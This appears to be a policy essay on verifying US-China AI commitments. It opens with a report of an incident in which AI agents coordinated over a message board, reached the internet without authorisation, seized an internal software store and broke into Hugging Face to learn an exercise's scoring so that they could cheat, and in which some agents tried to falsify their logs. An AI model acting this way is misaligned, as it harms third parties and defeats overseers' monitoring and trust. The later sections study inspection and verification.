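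OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that the company had recorded several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that it did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal software store. It repaired the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. An auditor who asked only whether OpenAI monitored its agents and investigated alerts would have found records of both.

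OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face only by comparing the two companies' evidence. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, while investigating what looked like a separate problem, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and its investigators had seen the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The companies could share this evidence because they were on good terms. A Chinese ministry with the same evidence as Hugging Face might not have shown it to an American company, which could have left each side with only part of the explanation.

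OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They relied mainly on the agents' message board and on transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

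| Question | What the investigators could reconstruct | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack | Whether a few ran on models other than the two known ones |
| What had OpenAI told them to do? | Solve an exercise by exploiting one specified flaw | Whether training had taught them to take requests from other agents as instructions |
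| Why did they attack? | Mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the exercise, so that they could cheat | How far errors in the AI-assisted analysis coloured this account |
| When did each step happen? | A sequence of events, with approximate times | Exact times, and why many agents stopped together early on 12 July |

The second row matters most to a foreign government that suspects a deliberate attack. In this case the instructions were evidence of an accident, but OpenAI supplied the transcripts and vouched for them, and the investigators had no direct access to its systems. Hugging Face's records could confirm what the agents did on its servers but not what instructions they had received. A state that had ordered such an attack could have tried to fabricate equally innocent-looking instructions afterwards. Daily hashes would at least have made a later rewrite detectable.

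The investigation also shows how an outsider can test whether a set of records is complete. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators noted the gaps this left, and by the third visit they had about 1,300. They then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because parts of some transcripts were missing. The additional records led them to expand and revise their report significantly. An inspector who left after two days would have had a worse account.

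Some agents had tried to falsify their own logs. The investigators found only small tests of this but could not rule out that they had missed more. No one could read more than a fraction of the material in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. Sol made mistakes that took them some time to catch. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

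METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the American agency that investigates plane crashes. Beijing would have even more reason to object to terms that let the company edit the findings.

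The agreed scope excluded some of the most useful questions, including how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had proposed looking for causes in particular training runs, which could take weeks or months. Regulators may not be able to answer these questions either, since The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that European reporting rules may not cover the research model that carried out most of the breach.

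### From a declared process to a rule that inspectors can check

Research on verifying AI agreements mostly concerns rules about computation. Baker and colleagues, drawing on the literature and 18 interviews with experts, reduce the problem to four claims that an inspector would have to confirm. For Heron, they would be that:

- the developer trained and used Heron as it declared;
- Heron, its data and its code meet the agreed rules, such as a limit on a test score;
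- the developer did no other large-scale work on the chips it declared;
- it has no large collection of chips that it did not declare.

A state that wants to cheat needs to defeat only the weakest of these checks, so excellent test reports do not make up for a poor count of chips.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to gather the evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. States could start using the methods that rely on people fairly soon, but the technical ones still need a lot of research, and someone could probably get round them today.

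The technical methods can confirm that a test ran on a particular model, but not that an executive read the result before signing the release. Human sources are better for checking the latter. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblowers could reveal whether most employees follow security rules that affect their daily work. A rule that only three executives apply would be much harder to check this way, because all three might keep quiet.

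A state that wants others to believe its declared process could therefore replace some of its vaguer promises with measurable rules. For example, inspectors might one day be able to check a promise that no version of Heron will run on more than 2,000 chips until it has scored below 20% on a named test. But a model can meet the limit and still be dangerous in a way that the test doesn't cover.

Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on the AI work done in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They expect only limited progress on verifying rules on AI weapons, even after five years of such effort, because weapons move around and armies will not let a rival examine how the weapons behave. So inspectors may be able to confirm how a company tested a model long before they can confirm how an army uses it.

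They also point out that states do not intend confidence-building measures to be verifiable, though some of the same techniques would suit these measures. A government that let inspectors check its declarations of doctrine and process would be accepting something closer to arms control. Governments that sign such declarations because they are voluntary might then refuse to sign.

### A programme that nobody declared

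Even complete and truthful records of a declared programme cannot show that the state has no other one. Harack and colleagues explain that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no equally simple way to prove that it lacks one. Even if it gives a convincing account of what one team does, it may be unable to show that no other team is doing something different. Similarly, a government can show inspectors its published doctrine, and even cases in which it punished officers for violating it, but would struggle to prove that no secret order overrides it.

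Counting chips narrows the gap, because if inspectors know how many chips a country has and can account for nearly all of their working time, little is left for a secret programme. But the remainder can still be large. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and the inspectors' measurements are accurate to within 2%. That 2% could hide the work of 20,000 chips, and Baker and colleagues count a few thousand chips working for several months as large-scale AI. The country might also make chips in secret. Harack and colleagues reply that money and engineers are limited too, so a country that puts more of them into its known factories has less left for hidden ones.

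Someone inside a hidden programme may also talk, as defectors did about Biopreparat. Whistleblower schemes work less well when few people know the secret and the state has chosen them for loyalty, which can be the case in a military unit.

A secret programme also does not have to train its own model. A military team could adapt a copy of Heron for targeting with far fewer chips, and every record of Heron's official training, testing and release would still be genuine. Baker and colleagues do not claim that most of their methods would detect work on that scale, and they warn that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error.

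## What a US-China exchange on doctrine and testing could contain

Scott Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to share practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of AI. Neither government has said which documents, if any, it would hand over.

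### The talks so far

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang for the first session in Manhattan on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him on the importance of moving "from opaque to more transparency". Greer said that export controls on chips were excluded, although Beijing has wanted to reopen that subject more than any other. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

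Both governments announced the results after Xi's visit to Washington later that week. The White House named the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said it would discuss "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting by November. It also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and also mentioned risks, benefits and a November exchange. But the ministry's summary did not list testing before release or human authority over decisions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). So only the American side has publicly promised an exchange about testing.

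The governments have not said who will staff the incident channel, which incidents they must report, or what should happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. He thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. An intrusion like the one on the Australian government portal would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

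It is unclear whether the November round took place. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November, but it cited no official statement. By early December, neither government seems to have published a result or a list of participants. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), a South China Morning Post article reprinted in The Korea Times, describes several recent meetings between the two countries' armed forces but does not mention an AI round. Officials may have met quietly, or may have counted their conversations around the Shenzhen summit as the round.

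The armed forces have separate talks. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. The two militaries are also drafting a memorandum on preventing accidents, though disagreements within the American administration have slowed it. Bessent and He can discuss how companies test commercial models, but neither commands the armed forces, so an exchange on military doctrine would need officers from the military talks.

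Trump and Xi may take up the subject again at the G20 summit in Florida on December 14 and 15, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reports that Trump said in early December that Xi would attend. Republic World's *North Korean Leader Kim Jong Un to Visit China 'Soon'* (2026) gives the venue as Trump's resort in Miami. No agenda for AI seems to be public.

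### What disclosure costs the state that gives it

According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials have argued that AI talks serve American security because they offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to say less in the talks.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that an arms agreement needs enough monitoring to assure each side that the other is complying, but that monitoring also shows a rival where weapons are and how to defeat them. If the required monitoring would leave a state too exposed to attack, the two sides cannot reach an agreement, even when both would be better off without an arms race. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in the inspections of Iraq after the Gulf War,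 the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

Suppose China keeps armed drones at ten bases and promises not to install software that would let them attack without an officer's approval. American inspectors may visit bases without warning, and they would recognise the software. But a base that Americans have toured is easier to destroy, so Chinese generals will show them at most six. Washington wants at least a 70% chance of catching any cheating that would give China a useful advantage. If cheating at a single base would do so, the inspectors must visit seven bases, which is more than China will allow. But if China would have to cheat at two or more bases, five visits give a 78% chance of finding at least one of them, and the governments can agree on five or six.

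A deal is therefore easier to reach when each visit exposes less. Disclosing doctrine and process is attractive partly because it exposes little. Knowing which office signs test reports does not help a rival find the drones or copy the model.

### When a procedure reveals a weakness

Some procedures are as useful to an attacker as a list of weapons. Suppose an army discloses that its air defence units may not fire until a headquarters approves, and that approval usually takes four minutes. A rival can plan an attack that takes three minutes, or jam the link to the headquarters. Stricter human control makes cutting such links more useful to an attacker. A rule that a crewless vehicle goes home when it loses contact with its operator is similarly reassuring, but an enemy who knows the rule can send the vehicle home with a jammer.

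Incident notices can reveal what a state cannot detect. Suppose China found traces of twelve American AI agents on its networks in one year, and Washington sent notices about three of them. Washington might have concealed the other nine, but if it had missed them, Chinese intelligence could compare the twelve cases and work out which methods escape American monitoring. A high threshold for notices would hide more of these gaps but leave more intrusions unexplained.

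Test results are also sensitive because they can reveal weaknesses. If a report shows that a targeting model mistakes inflatable decoys for tanks, an enemy could use decoys to fool it. But the same report could help a rival recognise an accident like that of the *Vincennes*. The most useful disclosures for preventing a misreading are therefore often about failures, which an army is particularly reluctant to admit to a possible enemy.

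States can avoid some of these problems by disclosing that a step took place, and when, but not what it found. The rival then has evidence about the process that it can't use to aim a jammer, though it also can't tell whether the test was any good.

### Unequal openness

The United States would start such an exchange with less information than China. Chinese officials can already read the GAO's findings, the Pentagon's leaked targeting doctrine, the court rulings on Claude and METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, while American officials have nothing comparable from China. If each government handed over ten new pages about its testing, American officials would probably learn more than their Chinese counterparts, and China would be making the larger concession.

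American sceptics can object that exchanging good practice would help a close competitor in return for statements that no Chinese auditor or newspaper could contradict. Trump has said he does not want to share America's technological lead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited September agreement might already be close to the most the relationship could allow, because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up. He still saw some value in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure.

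China has reasonable objections too. American openness is mostly a by-product of courts, auditors and the press, so Beijing can fairly say that Washington has conceded nothing and that the secret parts of American policy remain secret. The weaker side in a rivalry also needs secrecy more, since uncertainty about its forces helps protect them. Chinese diplomats have long argued that openness about nuclear intentions matters more than openness about the number of weapons. That position should in principle make China more willing to exchange doctrine than to count chips, though it also suits a government that wants to disclose as little as possible.

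Chinese officials also have reason to worry about how Washington would use their answers. UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政* reports that on 1 December China's commerce ministry complained about US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and investors over alleged theft of trade secrets. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the American side of the dialogue, so a Chinese developer that explained its testing to his delegation would be explaining it to the department that imposes sanctions. Global Times reports that the Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. A China Daily editorial published a few days earlier, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), had accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

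The worry about sanctions seems the most serious of these objections, because a promise not to use the answers for sanctions would be hard to keep. American officials could not forget what they had learned, and they could usually find another source to cite for it. Beijing would be safer showing sensitive records to inspectors who told Washington only whether a rule had been followed.

The governments could also answer the same questions rather than exchange documents of equal length. Washington would have to add something that is not already public, such as how often the deputy secretary of defense has waived the review of an autonomous weapon. Beijing could name the office that approves such weapons in China. Each government would learn something it doesn't know, and neither answer would help an attacker much.

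### One rule in four steps

Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) argues that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. A military version might be the rule that "no model is released to the armed forces before test X and approval Y".

Both governments would have to agree on the terms. Test X could consist of 1,000 simulated tasks that each give the model a chance to enter a computer outside its assignment. The model would pass if it entered such a computer no more than five times. Approval Y could be the signature of a named official who does not belong to the unit that asked for the model. "Release" would mean the first time any unit uses the model on live operational data, even in a trial, and "model" would include versions that contractors have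 retrained. An emergency exception is probably unavoidable, so each government would report each year how often it had used the exception.

The exchange then has four steps, and each government moves to the next only when both have finished the previous one. The table shows how a rival's belief might change. It starts with 300 sincere states, meaning states that follow the rule, and 700 insincere ones, and uses invented figures for how many complete each step.

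| Step | What a sincere state does | What an insincere state does | Still taking part: sincere, insincere | Belief that the state is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Written declaration | Defines each term and admits the exception | Copies the wording, or leaves "release" vague so that trials don't count | 300, 630 | 32% |
| 2. Questions in a seminar | Answers most questions and explains its refusals | Gives fluent answers that avoid dates and numbers | 270, 504 | 35% |
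| 3. Records for agreed inspectors | Lists every release and lets inspectors choose the files | Omits releases, forges files or refuses on security grounds | 216, 126 | 63% |
| 4. Notices for a year | Reports failures, and changes to the rule before they take effect | Reports trivial incidents and changes its practice by secret order | 162, 63 | 72% |

The declaration and the seminar barely change the rival's belief about whether a state is sincere, because an insincere state can prepare carefully worded statements for both. They are still necessary, since inspectors can't check a rule until its terms are defined. At the seminar, the rival could usefully ask whether a contractor that retrains a model has to repeat a particular test. If one official says yes and a colleague says no the following year, the rival learns that either someone lied or the army does not understand its own rule.

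At the third step, the state publishes hashes of its records in advance, so that later changes can be detected, and gives the inspectors a numbered list of the year's releases. Both governments might accept engineers from a neutral country as inspectors. Suppose the list has 40 releases and the inspectors pick eight at random. They check that each release was tested before it was signed and that the unit is using the same file the testers examined. If ten of the 40 releases skipped the test, the inspectors have a 92% chance of picking at least one of those ten. If only two skipped it, the chance falls to 36%. The inspectors report whether the eight files were in order but keep the list confidential, because the number of releases would show how quickly the army is adopting AI.

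An insincere state would do better to leave its worst releases off the list than to forge their files. The table assumes that only a quarter of the insincere states remaining after the seminar get through the inspection. If 60% could get through by hiding releases, the rival's belief would rise only to about 42%. The exchange therefore depends heavily on whether the rival has an independent way to notice a model missing from the list, such as a contract notice or a defector.

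A refusal at this step is also ambiguous. On the table's figures, 432 states refuse or fail the inspection, but 54 of them are sincere and may have refused because their generals won't let foreigners see the files. A rival that treated every refusal or failure as proof of bad faith would be wrong about one state in eight.

Notice of policy changes is the easiest part of the exchange and could start before the rest. When Trump's memorandum rescinded the 2024 guidance on AI and nuclear decisions, an arrangement like this would have required Washington to tell Beijing and to say whether the rule still applied elsewhere. A rival that receives such notice can tell a change of policy from a breach. But a government that planned to loosen its rules before a war would have reason to send the notice late.

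### False comfort, propaganda and leaks

A successful inspection could make a rival feel safer than it should. Eight files in good order show only that the army tested eight models, and it may have tested them carefully because it intends to attack with them. The governments can reduce this risk by having inspectors certify particular releases and nothing else, and by keeping the precautions they would take without inspections. But politicians tend to drop such qualifications, and a minister could easily describe the eight files as proof that the other side's military AI is safe.

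Either government might also join for the publicity, presenting its declaration at the UN as evidence of responsibility and then abandoning the exchange before the inspectors arrived. The governments could agree to publish nothing until both had completed the third step, so that neither gained publicity early. But until then, breaking a declaration would be less embarrassing than if it were public.

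A government that receives an incident notice could publicise it to make the sender look dangerous. Confidentiality is the obvious remedy, but it would be harder for the United States to provide than for China, because the American press and Congress are good at obtaining such documents. A Chinese official would have to assume that any notice might appear in an American newspaper. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

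Leaks of know-how worry American officials more. A good test of whether a model can break into computers is also a good way to train a model to do it. Chan suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The four steps partly protect sensitive information, because the inspectors confirm that the army ran the test but don't pass on the tasks in it. American companies have also published much of what they know about testing, so an exchange may give away little more about testing commercial models, though it would probably give away more about testing military ones.

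The United States has reason to share some safety know-how with China. If Chinese engineers learn from American ones how to keep an AI agent within its assigned task, a runaway Chinese agent is less likely to get into an American hospital's systems. The United States would benefit from that even if China planned to use the same agent in a war, although American forces would then face an agent that followed orders more reliably. Sharing a test of how well a model finds flaws in naval communications would bring no comparable benefit, so a sensible American delegation would not offer it.
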